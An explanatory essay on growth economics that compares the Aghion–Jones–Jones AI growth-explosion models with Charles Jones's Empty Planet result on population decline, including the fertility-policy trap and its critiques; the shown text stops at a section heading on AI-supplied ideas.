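# Could AI-driven growth lead to an empty planet? Growth explosion and stagnation in the economics of AI

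## The question and the growth model behind it

The economics of long-run growth tries to explain why average incomes rise over decades and centuries. The leading answer since 1990 has been that people discover new ideas (better seeds, medicines, machines, ways of organising work) that everyone can then use. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to this theory because machines may come to do some or all of the discovering. If they do all of it, growth could accelerate without limit. If people remain necessary and their number falls, as birth rates in rich countries now imply, then under the same theory living standards stop rising while the population shrinks.

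On 7 October 2020, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, held a webinar on both forecasts with the University of Virginia's Human and Machine Intelligence group. The date comes from Oxford University's events listing, OxTalks' *Economic Growth in the Long Run* (2020), and the transcript is GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*. Benjamin Jones, who studies innovation and scientific progress at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, presented the explosion case. Charles (Chad) Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford's business school, presented what he calls the Empty Planet, after a book on falling birth rates by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. Anton Korinek moderated, and Rachael Ngai and Philip Trammell commented.

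The two speakers, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, had written the explosion paper together with the French economist Philippe Aghion. It is a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Benjamin Jones described its contents as toy models, built to show what one would have to believe for each outcome to occur. Charles Jones said his own paper was a study of one force and not a prediction. The organisers' announcement wrongly referred to "continuously declining living standards" in the Empty Planet. In Charles Jones's result, living standards level off while the population keeps declining.

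### The record that any theory has to fit

GDP per person in the United States has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022). Because that growth compounds, real income per person is now 18 to 20 times what it was in 1870, Benjamin Jones said in a San Francisco Fed talk, *AI in Research & Development* (2026).

The steadiness of this growth is puzzling. Electricity, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived during those 150 years, but none of them moved growth away from 2 percent for long. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), an earlier San Francisco Fed talk in the same series, Charles Jones argued that ideas are getting harder to find, so the economy needs one great invention after another just to maintain that rate. AI might be the next such invention and keep growth at 2 percent for another half-century.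 Jones leaned towards a larger effect over the next 25 years and called a continuation of the 2 percent trend the worst case, which leaves out his own Empty Planet scenario.

### Why ideas differ from goods

In the webinar, Charles Jones compared an apple with the fundamental theorem of calculus. If one person eats the apple, nobody else can, but a billion people can use the theorem at once without using it up. Economists call the apple rival and the theorem nonrival. Paul Romer worked out in 1990 what this difference means for growth, and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2018.

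The consequence is increasing returns to scale, and the argument for it is short. Suppose a firm wants to double its output. It can build an identical factory on identical land, with the same machines and as many workers again. It does not have to invent the product a second time, because one blueprint serves both factories. Doubling the rival inputs is therefore enough to double output, and if the firm improves the blueprint as well, output more than doubles. In the simplest version, with people as the only rival input, the production function is

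Y = A^σ × N

where Y is output, N the number of people, A the stock of ideas, and σ (sigma) a positive number for how strongly knowledge raises production. With σ equal to 1, twice the people make twice the output; twice the people with twice the ideas make four times as much. Machines and natural resources are missing from this equation. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, argues that for the question of a shrinking population they can stay out without much loss. They come back below, when machines start to do research.

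Dividing both sides by N gives income per person, A^σ, so a person's income depends on the total stock of ideas and not on ideas per head. Capital works differently, because a million office workers need a million computers but can all use the same spreadsheet program.

Ideas cross borders, so a country like Luxembourg also grows through inventions made elsewhere. The population in the equation is therefore the combined population of all the countries producing ideas, which may in time mean the whole world.

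### The idea production function

If income depends on the stock of ideas, growth depends on how fast the stock increases. The equation for this is the idea production function:

new ideas per year = c × R^λ × A^φ

R is research input, in the simplest case the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they find in a year; when it is 3/4, they find only 68 percent more. The constant c sets the units. The parameter φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects new discovery, and much of the later argument depends on it.

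Some forces raise φ and others lower it. Calculus and the microscope raised it by making later discoveries easier. But researchers may have found the biggest ideas first, leaving fewer to discover, which would lower φ. Another force that lowers it is what Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge: as science accumulates, each researcher can master only a narrower part of it. To see what different values of φ mean, suppose the stock of ideas doubles while the number of researchers stays the same.

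| Value of φ | New ideas per year | Yearly growth rate of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | double | unchanged |
| 0.5 | rise by 41 percent | falls by 29 percent |
| 0 | unchanged | halves |
| −2 | fall to a quarter | falls to an eighth |

The right-hand column is the one that matters for growth, since growth is a proportional change. It is also what economists mean when they say that ideas are getting harder to find. The phrase requires only that φ be below 1. At φ = 0.5 old discoveries still help with new ones, just not enough to keep the growth rate up. A negative φ is a much stronger condition, under which even the yearly number of new ideas falls unless research input grows. (Charles Jones often writes β for 1 − φ, so that a larger β means ideas get harder to find faster. His reading of the aggregate US data puts φ near −2.)

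### Constant growth from constant numbers, or from growing ones

Romer's model sets φ equal to 1, and the simple version also sets λ equal to 1. Existing knowledge then cancels out of the growth rate of knowledge, which becomes c × R. If a world has 10 million researchers and each million adds 0.2 percentage points to growth, knowledge grows at 2 percent every year. With σ equal to 1, income per person also grows at 2 percent, so a constant population produces constant growth forever. Economists call this endogenous growth because policy can permanently change the growth rate. For example, moving another 5 million people into research would raise it to 3 percent.

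The model's prediction fails when the population grows. If the 10 million researchers increase by 1 percent a year, there are about 20 million after 70 years and 40 million after 140, so growth should rise to 4 percent and then to 8. In fact, the population and the number of researchers both rose a great deal while growth stayed near 2 percent. In the webinar, Charles Jones gave this mismatch as the reason he, Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom developed an alternative in the 1990s.

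That alternative, semi-endogenous growth, keeps the equation and lets φ be less than 1. The growth rate of knowledge is now

c × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

and it can hold steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Let the population grow at rate n, with a fixed share of it in research. The top then grows at λn, and the bottom at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of knowledge. Setting them equal shows that knowledge grows at λn/(1 − φ), and income per person at σ times that. Growth per person is proportional to population growth.

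With σ = 1, λ = 1 and φ = −2, the factor of proportionality is one third. A population growing at 1 percent a year then yields long-run income growth of a third of a percent a year, which doubles incomes in about 210 years. Income growth of 2 percent a year would double them in 35. If the population is constant, income growth that starts at 2 percent a year falls to 0.5 percent after 50 years and 0.3 percent after 100, although incomes keep rising without limit. A one-time doubling of the population raises incomes by about 26 percent in the long run but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, whereas in Romer's model it doubles the growth rate permanently.

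Charles Jones explains the gap between a third of a percent and 2 percent by breaking down US growth since about 1950. Of the 2 percentage points a year, he credits roughly 0.5 to rising education, 0.2 to a larger share of the population in work, 0.3 to a better allocation of talent and resources, 0.7 to a larger share of people in research, and the remaining 0.3 to population growth. Every source except population growth has a natural limit, since people cannot spend their whole lives at school and the share of them doing research cannot pass 100 percent. The numbers are, as he says, a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 0.3 for better allocation is a rough figure based on mixed evidence, and the split between research share and population depends on an assumed factor of one third. The qualitative conclusion is more reliable: past growth relied heavily on changes that can happen only once,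 and when they end, population growth is the only lasting source of growth in the model.

Better researchers could substitute for a growing number of researchers only if their quality rose exponentially, and schooling does not raise it that way. Twenty years of education make a researcher more productive by some fixed multiple, and the next generation has to repeat that education to get the same gain. People can supply exponential growth in research input because they multiply in proportion to their numbers. Machines may be able to do the same, because an economy can use part of its output to build more of them, and the more it produces, the more it can build.

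### Tasks, machines and the elasticity of substitution

Aghion and colleagues model AI as the latest stage of automation, which began with the spinning jenny, rather than as an artificial person. Following earlier work by Joseph Zeira and by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, they divide production into tasks, each performed by either labour or capital. Automation means that capital replaces labour in a task.

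The standard examples of automation come from farming. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti mention threshing, which once took many workers and is now done by a combine harvester. Tilling the soil has passed from manual labour to an ox and plough and then to a tractor steered by GPS. Automation changes who or what performs the task, but not the task itself. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine once the machine is more productive, relative to its cost, than the worker.

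Research also divides into tasks. Benjamin Jones, describing his own field, says an empirical economist picks a question, looks for data, chooses a method, finds that the data are flawed, looks for other data, perhaps builds a theory, tries to break the result and writes it up. Statistical software took over the arithmetic long ago. How much automating a task speeds up research as a whole depends on how well the tasks can replace one another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

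Dinner in a restaurant takes cooking and serving. If the kitchen becomes a hundred times faster and the waiters do not, the customers are hardly better off, because extra cooking is a poor replacement for missing service. The elasticity between the two tasks is low. Between a blue delivery van and a white one it is practically infinite. For a sense of the magnitudes, take two equally important tasks that each start at 1 unit, with total output also at 1, and let a machine raise one of them to 100:

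| Elasticity of substitution | Total output |
|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 |

Raising the machine's task from 100 to infinity would make the first two totals infinite. With an elasticity of 0.5, the total would rise only from 1.98 to 2. Benjamin Jones used the 0.5 case in his 2026 talk, and said that his research with Mohammad Ahmadpoor suggests that tasks in science and invention combine in about this way. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1, below which every task is essential and success at the others can't make up for a missing one.

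### Whether ideas need people

The two forecasts disagree because R stands for different things in each. In the Empty Planet, R is people. Their number falls every year, so the flow of new ideas shrinks and the stock of knowledge approaches a ceiling. In the explosion case, R is machines. More ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and more machines find more ideas, so the loop needs no people. φ still matters in this case, because better machines do not replenish the supply of ideas left to find.

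Between those poles, the elasticity of substitution among research tasks determines how much automation is enough. If it is above 1, researchers are dispensable even if machines never learn some of their tasks, and Aghion and colleagues show that ordinary capital accumulation would, under fairly general conditions, make growth explode without further automation. Growth has not exploded, which is one of their reasons for treating an elasticity below 1 as the natural case. This is an inference from the historical record, not a measurement, and it fails if φ is low enough to prevent an explosion even with an elasticity above 1. But if they are right, people remain necessary until machines can perform every research task.

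Charles Jones has since seen AI do some of his own tasks. In a 2025 talk, he described giving OpenAI's reasoning model o1 Pro a problem in the theory of optimal population that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard that morning. In five minutes, it returned five pages of equations and the right answer. He added that he had been a little lucky, since the model also made mistakes, and wondered whether it could do everything he does in two, five or ten years. In his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he still saw a role for people, since computers invert matrices at enormous speed but somebody has to decide which matrix to invert.

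Charles Jones had made the same point about the Empty Planet in 2020. He told the webinar that "people are a necessary input" in his production function, and that AI might change that. In his closing remarks, Benjamin Jones likewise said that which of the two trajectories occurs depends on whether machines can automate the production of ideas. Charles Jones then asked whether the AI revolution would come soon enough to avoid the Empty Planet.

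## Why a shrinking population would end growth: the Empty Planet result

Charles Jones derives the Empty Planet result from standard growth models by changing one assumption. He assumes that the population shrinks by a fixed percentage, η (eta), every year forever, instead of growing or staying constant. This happens if women keep having fewer than about 2.1 children each on average, the number that keeps a population constant. With thirty years between generations, 1.8 children per woman means a decline of about 0.5 percent a year, and 1.55 means a decline of about 1 percent. In the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones used, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.6 in Germany and 1.4 in Japan. This section treats η as a constant and leaves aside why families choose these numbers.

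Jones also assumes that everyone produces goods and ideas at the same time, so research input R is the whole population N. A fixed split between workers and researchers would give the same results. With σ equal to 1, income per person grows at the same rate as the stock of knowledge A, so one calculation covers both.

### Adding up the growth that is left

In Romer's model, knowledge grows at the rate c × N. When N falls by 1 percent a year, the growth rate also falls by 1 percent a year (from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, then to 0.98). If g is today's growth rate, the rate after t years is

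g × e^(−ηt)

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Adding up these growth rates from today to year t gives the total rise in knowledge:

log(A_t ÷ A_0) = (g ÷ η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))

As the years pass, e^(−ηt) shrinks towards zero and the right-hand side approaches g ÷ η. Growth never stops, but all future growth adds up to a finite amount, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. Knowledge and income per person therefore approach a ceiling of e^(g/η) times today's level. If growth starts at 1 percent and the population falls by 1 percent a year, the ceiling is e, or about 2.7, times today's income.

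The starting value of 1 percent is the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined inputs, which Jones uses to measure the stock of ideas. It is half the growth rate of US income per person. Most of the other half comes from schooling and more people in work, which add nothing to the stock of ideas in this model.

Semi-endogenous growth adds a second drag. Writing β for 1 − φ, as Jones does, the growth rate of knowledge is

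c × N^λ × A^(−β)

Here the fall in N lowers growth, and so does the rise in A, because ideas get harder to find. The equation looks harder to solve than Romer's, but one step simplifies it. Multiplying both sides by A^β moves all the knowledge terms to the left and leaves only the population on the right. The left-hand side is now the yearly increase in A^β, divided by β, and adding up over the years works as before:

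(A_t ÷ A_0)^β = 1 + (βg ÷ λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))

The last bracket again approaches 1, so the ceiling is (1 + βg/λη)^(1/β) times today's level. Jones takes two pairs of values from the research-productivity estimates of Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the expression in brackets is 4, and its cube root puts the ceiling at 1.59 times today's income. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2, the ceiling is the square root of 3.67, or 1.91. Income per person would thus rise by another 60 to 90 percent and then level off. The path for λ = 1 and β = 3 looks like this next to Romer's:

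| Years from now | Population | Income, Romer | Growth, Romer | Income, semi-endogenous | Growth, semi-endogenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00% | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| 50 | 61% | 1.48 | 0.61% | 1.30 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.88 | 0.37% | 1.43 | 0.13% |
| 200 | 14% | 2.37 | 0.14% | 1.53 | 0.04% |
| Limit | 0% | 2.72 | 0% | 1.59 | 0% |

In the semi-endogenous case, most of the slowdown comes early. Growth falls to 0.28 percent after 50 years, when three fifths of the original population remains.

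Jones also calculates how long knowledge takes to get halfway to its ceiling. He gives 85 to 133 years for the semi-endogenous model and about 250 for Romer's. He applies these figures to the example above, but his formulas give them only if the population falls by 0.5 percent a year. At 1 percent, they give 49 to 73 years for the semi-endogenous model and 97 for Romer's. The slower decline of 0.5 percent also raises the ceilings, to between 1.9 and 2.5 times today's income in the semi-endogenous model and to 7.4 times in Romer's.

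The ceiling depends only on the ratio of g to η, so faster initial growth has the same effect as a slower population decline. In the January 2020 version of the paper, Jones started from 2 percent growth with the population falling by 1 percent a year, and reported ceilings of 7.4 (Romer) and 1.9 (semi-endogenous, with λ = 1 and β = 3). Doubling the ratio from 1 to 2 nearly triples Romer's ceiling but raises the semi-endogenous one by only a fifth, because the latter's formula takes a cube root. Romer's model also fits the historical record badly, so the lower range is more credible.

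### A century of research

*Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (Kuruc, 2024) shows that when λ equals 1, the stock of knowledge in these models depends only on how many person-years people have lived so far, not on how much time has passed. A population of eight billion that shrinks by 1 percent a year will live 800 billion more person-years in total, as many as a constant population of eight billion lives in a century. The Empty Planet's ceiling is therefore the level that today's population would reach in 100 years if it stayed constant. If the decline is 0.5 percent a year, the ceiling is the level it would reach in 200 years.

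In the semi-endogenous model, income has a ceiling only if the population never stops shrinking. If the population settled at any positive number, even a low one, living standards would keep rising without limit, although ever more slowly. With λ = 1 and β = 3, eight billion people would need 233 years of research to double income from today's level. A steady population of one billion would need eight times as long, nearly 1,900 years, but could then go on to double it again. If the population instead shrank from eight billion by 1 percent a year, income would never double, because all future research would add up to only what eight billion people would do in a century.

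Kuruc uses this result to argue against the usual reading of such models, in which more people make everyone richer. The economist Edmund Phelps wrote in 1968 that he would not want to halve the population of the past, for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc answers that halving it would delay everyone else as well as Mozart, so the same number of people would live without his music. By this reasoning, a shrinking population prevents later, richer person-years from happening but does not make any given person-year poorer. If λ is below 1, the same number of person-years even raises income slightly more when the population shrinks, because fewer researchers at a time duplicate less of each other's work. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2, 800 billion person-years raise income to 1.91 times today's level if a shrinking population lives them, and to 1.73 times if a constant one lives them within a century.

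This does not refute Jones's result, because income per person at each date still levels off. But it means that most of the loss consists of people who never live, and whether that counts as a loss is an ethical question. Samuel Kortum, discussing Jones's paper at the Hoover Institution in June 2022, felt wistful imagining the last million people on earth but was not sure he minded if they were "only 2.7 times richer than us". At a decline of 1 percent a year, the population would fall to one million in about 900 years.

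All these calculations assume that the share of people doing research stays constant. Romer noted that in a very small population, research stops because the market for an invention may be too small to pay for the work. Jones avoids this problem by letting people come upon ideas in the course of ordinary work. Kuruc gives another reason to set the problem aside. A larger market makes a patent worth more, but it also raises the value of the labour that a would-be inventor gives up, and in a simple model the two effects cancel. They need not cancel when the population is changing, because a patent pays off in the future, and a shrinking market means fewer future customers. In Sasaki and Hoshida's model (*The Effects of Negative Population Growth*, 2016), people leave research as the population falls, and technological progress drops to zero. If the research share does fall with the population,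 Jones's ceiling is too high.

### More capital for each person

Sasaki and Hoshida nevertheless find that income per person can grow forever in a shrinking population. When people die, they leave their factories, houses and roads to the survivors, so capital per person rises. But their model assumes that capital never wears out.

Jones relaxes that assumption. If a society stops investing, its capital shrinks at the rate of depreciation while its population shrinks at η, so capital per person rises only if the population shrinks faster than capital depreciates. Jones puts depreciation at 3 to 5 percent a year or more and population decline at perhaps 1 percent or less. At those rates, capital per person settles at a constant level, as in Robert Solow's standard growth model, and adds nothing to long-run growth.

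A shrinking population does bring a one-time gain in income per person, because the survivors inherit capital. In Solow's model, with depreciation at 5 percent a year, a population decline of 1 percent a year and an exponent of one third on capital in the production function, income per person ends up about 12 percent higher than it would with a constant population. It still stops growing once it reaches that higher level.

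Daitoh (2020), in *Rates of Population Decline in Solow and Semi-Endogenous Growth Models*, agrees that the rates of population decline needed for a different outcome look too fast to match the data, but shows that spillovers from accumulated knowledge can lower them to a realistic level in a semi-endogenous model. The capital escape therefore remains possible in some models, though it is a special case.

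Land and minerals do not depreciate like machines, but they may not be able to take the place of capital. If the elasticity of substitution between people and resources is below 1, even infinite resources per person yield a finite income. Jones illustrates this by asking whether the only person on earth, like Robinson Crusoe, would have an extremely high income. She would own all the land and resources but could farm or mine only a tiny part of them.

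### Better-educated researchers

If R measures researchers' skill as well as their number, average skill would have to grow by 1 percent a year to keep research input constant while the population falls by 1 percent a year. After 500 years, each researcher would need to be about 150 times as productive as one today.

Whether education can do this depends on one exponent. Suppose study adds to the average person's skill, h, each year in proportion to h^ψ (psi), while a fixed share of that skill fades. Skill levels off if ψ is below 1 and grows faster than exponentially if ψ is above 1. It grows at a steady exponential rate only if ψ is exactly 1, as Robert Lucas assumed in an influential 1988 model. Jones calls this condition a knife-edge. Since every generation starts school afresh, the return to a year of school would have to keep rising from one generation to the next for skill to keep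 growing, and Jones notes that no one has documented such a rise in data on individuals.

Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira (2022), in *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?*, reply to Jones with a model in which growth continues as population shrinks. They replace the number of people in the idea production function with total human capital (skill per person times people), and show that knowledge keeps growing as long as this total does. The mathematics is sound, but their equation for skill is linear, so they assume the knife-edge case. In their basic version, the growth rate of total human capital does not depend on population size.

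In their second version, stagnation is harder to avoid because a falling population raises skill through smaller school classes, which evidence suggests help pupils only modestly. Suppose skill per person would grow at a net 0.5 percent a year with a constant population, and a 1 percent annual population decline adds 0.1 percentage points through smaller classes. Skill per person then grows at 0.6 percent a year, but total human capital falls by 0.4 percent a year, and technology approaches a ceiling as in Jones's model. When Boikos and colleagues choose parameters to fit the data, technology stagnates in the very long run. Income per person keeps rising only because of the disputed assumption that each person's skill never stops growing.

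A society could also put more of its people to work on ideas. Kortum told the Hoover audience that "we hardly tap the potential ingenuity already on Earth". Urbanisation might help too, since people can keep moving to cities while the total population falls. Jones writes that this could delay the Empty Planet if city dwellers produce more ideas per person than people in the countryside.

But such gains could only delay the problem, as Kortum acknowledged. If the share of people producing ideas doubled overnight, a 1 percent annual decline in population would bring their number back to where it started in about 70 years. In the semi-endogenous model with λ = 1 and β = 3, the doubling raises the ceiling on income from 1.59 to 1.91 times today's level. A second doubling would raise it to 2.35 times, but the share cannot exceed 100 percent, and migration to cities must end once everyone lives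 in one.

### When knowledge decays

Each of these escapes softens or postpones the result, but loss of knowledge would make it worse. Jones's main model assumes that knowledge is never lost, so a thousand people could in principle use everything that eight billion had learned. History gives reasons to doubt that assumption. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years and that the small population of Flinders Island died out entirely. Kremer thought such losses probably had limited importance for the world as a whole, but a world with very few people might lose technology as Tasmania did.

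Suppose that a fixed fraction d of the stock of knowledge disappears each year. The growth rate of knowledge is then

c × N^λ × A^(−β) − d

As the population vanishes, the first term goes to zero, and knowledge ends up shrinking at the rate d. Even a small loss changes the outcome. In an example with λ = 1, β = 3 and d = 0.1 percent a year, the population falls by 1 percent a year and new ideas at first add 1 percent a year to knowledge. Income per person peaks after about 140 years at 1.34 times today's level, then declines. It returns to today's level after some 550 years, when about 33 million people remain.

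Decay also makes the difference between a small population and a declining one less sharp. Some people must replace the knowledge that others forget, so income in a constant population can rise only until new ideas just balance the losses. Long-run living standards then depend on the size of that population. In the same example, income would level off at 2.15 times today's level with eight billion people and at 1.71 times with four billion.

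No one knows how large d might be. Kuruc describes the depreciation of knowledge as essentially unstudied, and Jones suggests that modern storage may be good enough to prevent losses. But a stored blueprint is of little use without people who can read it and build from it, so the possibility that knowledge depreciates deserves more attention than economists have given it.

Without decay, the Empty Planet is a gradual slowdown. Gilson (2022) reports in *Baby Bust* that Jones does not see it as a collapse, since living standards in his model never fall, and does not think it is imminent. In the paper, Jones writes that the results "are not a forecast", and he names developments that could make the model wrong about the future even if the forces in it are real. Medicine might reduce mortality to zero, so that the population could grow despite low fertility. Evolution might favour groups that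 have many children. Automation and AI might make people so much better at producing ideas, or produce so many themselves, that living standards keep rising while the population declines. Research input would then no longer depend on person-years alone, so their finite number would not have to limit living standards.

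## Fertility choice and the danger of acting too late

The Empty Planet result takes the rate of population decline as given. In the second half of the paper, Jones lets families choose how many children to have and asks what the best policy would be. If society adopts that policy early enough, population and living standards both grow exponentially, an outcome he calls the Expanding Cosmos, but after a long delay even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

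### What families leave out

People in the model divide their time between working and raising children. Their welfare at each date is

log c + ε × log N

where c is consumption per person, N is the number of living descendants, and ε (epsilon) is the weight a family gives to having them. Jones infers an ε of 0.26, so 1 percent more descendants are worth as much to a family as 0.26 percent more consumption. Later welfare counts for less, at a discount rate ρ (rho) of 1.11 percent a year, which is also the death rate when life expectancy is 90.

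Parents love their children but ignore the ideas those children may add to the world's stock. A child might become the next Marie Curie, but because ideas are nonrival, almost all of the benefit would go to other families. Economists call such a benefit to outsiders an externality. They measure the loss from ignoring it by comparing families' choices with those of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who takes every effect into account. Jones's planner has the same welfare function as the families but also counts the ideas, so it wants more births.

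In Jones's calibration, families spend an eighth of their time on children, and the population falls by 0.5 percent a year. The planner would have them spend 46 percent. In the long run, the population would then grow by 1.16 percent a year and income per person by 0.43 percent. With thirty years between generations, these population growth rates correspond to 1.8 children per woman when families choose and about three under the planner. The 46 percent figure is probably too high, because the model ignores age. In the model, moving from the families' outcome to the planner's requires 3.7 times as many births, whereas three children per woman is only about 1.7 times as many as 1.8.

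### Why there are three steady states

A steady state is a path along which growth rates stay constant. To find the planner's steady states, Jones calculates what the whole population is worth, V, in years of consumption per person:

V = (ε + λz) ÷ ρ, where z = g ÷ (ρ + βg)

Here g is the growth rate of knowledge, z is the value of the new ideas, and λ and β, defined earlier, are 0.75 and 2. Families leave out z, so for them V is about 23 years. A higher V justifies spending more time raising children. In this calibration, population growth equals 3.8 percent minus 1/V, where 3.8 percent is the rate if people did nothing but raise children.

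V depends on population growth as well as determining it. If the population grows forever, knowledge keeps growing too, and the ideas of additional people have value. If the population shrinks forever, g falls to zero and z with it. The planner then values people exactly as families do and chooses the same decline. The Empty Planet is therefore one of the planner's own steady states. Two others also satisfy both conditions:

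| | Empty Planet | Middle | Expanding Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth per year | −0.5% | 0.26% | 1.16% |
| Time spent on children | 12.5% | 28% | 46% |
| Growth of income per person | 0 | 0.10% | 0.43% |
| V, in years of consumption | 23 | 28 | 38 |

### The point of no return

Where the planner ends up depends on a quantity that Jones loosely calls knowledge per person:

x = A^β ÷ N^λ

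In his units, x is also 1 divided by the growth rate of knowledge. TFP growth of 1 percent corresponds to an x of 100, and growth of 0.25 percent to an x of 400. As x rises, one more person's ideas add proportionally less to existing knowledge, and the planner wants fewer births.

The growth rate of x is β times the growth rate of knowledge minus λ times the growth rate of the population. These two terms are equal at the middle steady state, where x is about 1,020, but the balance is unstable. If x is slightly higher, knowledge grows more slowly, which tends to bring x back down, but the planner also chooses slower population growth, which pushes x up by more, so x keeps rising. Once x reaches about 1,600, the planner lets the population shrink, and income rises by only another 31 percent from then on. If x starts slightly below 1,020, the same forces work in reverse and lead to the Expanding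 Cosmos.

While families decide for themselves, the population shrinks and x rises every year. The point of no return comes when x passes 1,020, which means TFP growth has dropped to about 0.1 percent a year. If TFP growth starts at 1 percent and the population falls by 0.5 percent a year, this happens after about 240 years under Jones's equations. By then, the population would be 30 percent of its initial size and income per person about twice its initial level.

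A real society would have to act earlier than the one in the model, because actual populations respond slowly to a change in births, while population growth in the model responds at once. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, describes a simulation in which every country with below-replacement fertility returns to replacement immediately, yet the world population in 2100 is only 17 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. According to Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, a return to replacement fertility would lower American living standards for several decades, while the harm from continued low fertility is probably small and arrives late. A government looking a few decades ahead would therefore have reason to wait.

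In the GovAI webinar, Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, called this result "a really important and novel insight". He advised people who want to influence the very long run to look for systems with several stable outcomes, some much better than others, before the world settles into one. Forecasts of a growth explosion do not usually provide such an opportunity. Trammell credited Ben Garfinkel with observing that a philanthropist who foresaw electric power decades in advance might have had no useful way to act on that knowledge. In Jones's model, by contrast, people can act by raising births while x is still low.

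### How much the trap depends on its premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Left to themselves, families have too few children to maintain the population.
2. The right policy maximises the families' own welfare function, with the value of ideas included.
3. An additional person's ideas are worth a lot while knowledge per person is low, and less and less as it rises.
4. Only people produce ideas.

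The evidence for low fertility has strengthened since Jones wrote. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, report that lifetime births per woman have not recovered where they have fallen low. In an essay on population and progress, they put average fertility in the 115 richest countries at 1.5 children, which implies a population decline of about 1.1 percent a year. They add that no policy has ever produced a lasting return to above-replacement fertility. Unlike the planner, governments have no known way to set the number of births.

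The Expanding Cosmos also disappears from the model if the population falls by 0.55 percent a year instead of 0.5 and Jones's other inputs stay the same. Families then spend the same eighth of their time on fewer children, which implies that each child takes more time. The planner decides that having more children is not worth the time, and lets the population shrink no matter how early it takes over. If families spend only a tenth of their time on children, the Expanding Cosmos returns.

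The welfare function matters just as much. In his comments on Jones's paper at the Hoover Institution, Kortum noted that the planner is indifferent between the two futures at a certain value of x. He argued that if the Empty Planet seems much worse than the other future, economists should change the planner's preferences, and if it doesn't, they may need to reconsider their aversion to slow growth.

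With the other numbers fixed, the trap exists only if the planner's ε lies between about 0.24 and 0.29, so a small change from Jones's 0.26 is enough to remove it. Below that range, the planner always lets the population shrink, and above it, the planner wants a growing population however late it takes over. Jones's value comes from how families behave now. But he also cites an argument by Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning that society may care about future generations for their own sake, as well as through their parents. A planner who did so could easily have an ε of 0.3, and would then never be trapped.

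Trammell thought the trap was fairly robust, and pointed out that it persists under a more utilitarian welfare function that gives diminishing weight to additional people. But he acknowledged that this function ranks outcomes in the same order as Jones's, so it doesn't test the result independently. Jones runs a harder test in his appendix by varying θ (theta), which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value and equals 1 in the main model. All three steady states remain when θ is 0.7, but when it is 1.5, a value well within the range economists use, only the Empty Planet is left unless ideas matter much more than Jones assumes.

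Trammell also considered research that takes workers out of production. If his rough calculations are right, both stable outcomes remain and the bad one becomes worse. Research can stop completely while many people are still alive, because adding to so much knowledge is no longer worth the lost output. The trap comes from having too few people. Trammell joked that destroying ideas would provide an escape, since it would lower x, but for any given number of births, having less knowledge would make every later generation poorer.

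Kuruc's person-year argument is a more basic objection to the planner's reasons for wanting more births. The welfare function adds up welfare across dates, so it is higher when ideas arrive early, but a larger population does not make any given person-year better. More births could still be good because more people would live before a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, ended humanity. Even that advantage can disappear if a dangerous invention ends humanity instead, since a larger population reaches the invention sooner. A planner who discounts the future still has a reason to want ideas early, but the case for more births then depends on impatience or on the value of additional lives.

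### How large the idea externality is

The planner's preference for more births also depends on how strongly population raises income. In Jones's calibration, a population that is permanently 1 percent larger eventually has 0.375 percent higher income per person. If ideas get harder to find somewhat faster, with β at 2.5 instead of 2, that figure falls to 0.3 percent and the Expanding Cosmos disappears. The Expanding Cosmos remains with λ at 1 and β at 3, the other pair of values Jones takes from the research-productivity estimates. Jones also cites idea-based models in which families have too many children rather than too few.

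Crowding of natural resources works against the externality. Kuruc uses the share of world income that goes to resource owners to estimate that a 1 percent smaller population would raise income per person by 0.05 percent through reduced crowding, far less than the 0.375 percent loss in Jones's model. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, weigh both effects in one model and likewise conclude that a slightly larger population would probably raise long-run income per person. But Kuruc warns against applying the resource estimate to populations much larger than today's. In the Expanding Cosmos, the population doubles every 60 years and grows a thousandfold in 600, so resources could become a serious constraint even if they hardly matter now.

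Historical comparisons seem to point the other way. In *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (NBER, 2026), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found that a birth rate lower by one birth per 100 people was associated with about 16 percent more TFP growth over 30 years. They suggest that a shortage of workers encourages firms to invent labour-saving technology. The economics blogger Noah Smith objects that their cross-country result for output weakens as they control for more differences between countries. Even if the finding is right, it is weak evidence about Jones's externality, which is global, because comparing countries cannot reveal a benefit that all of them share. Geruso and Spears give the example of efficient white LED lighting, which researchers in Japan invented and which benefited people in countries with high and low birth rates alike.

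### If AI supplies the ideas

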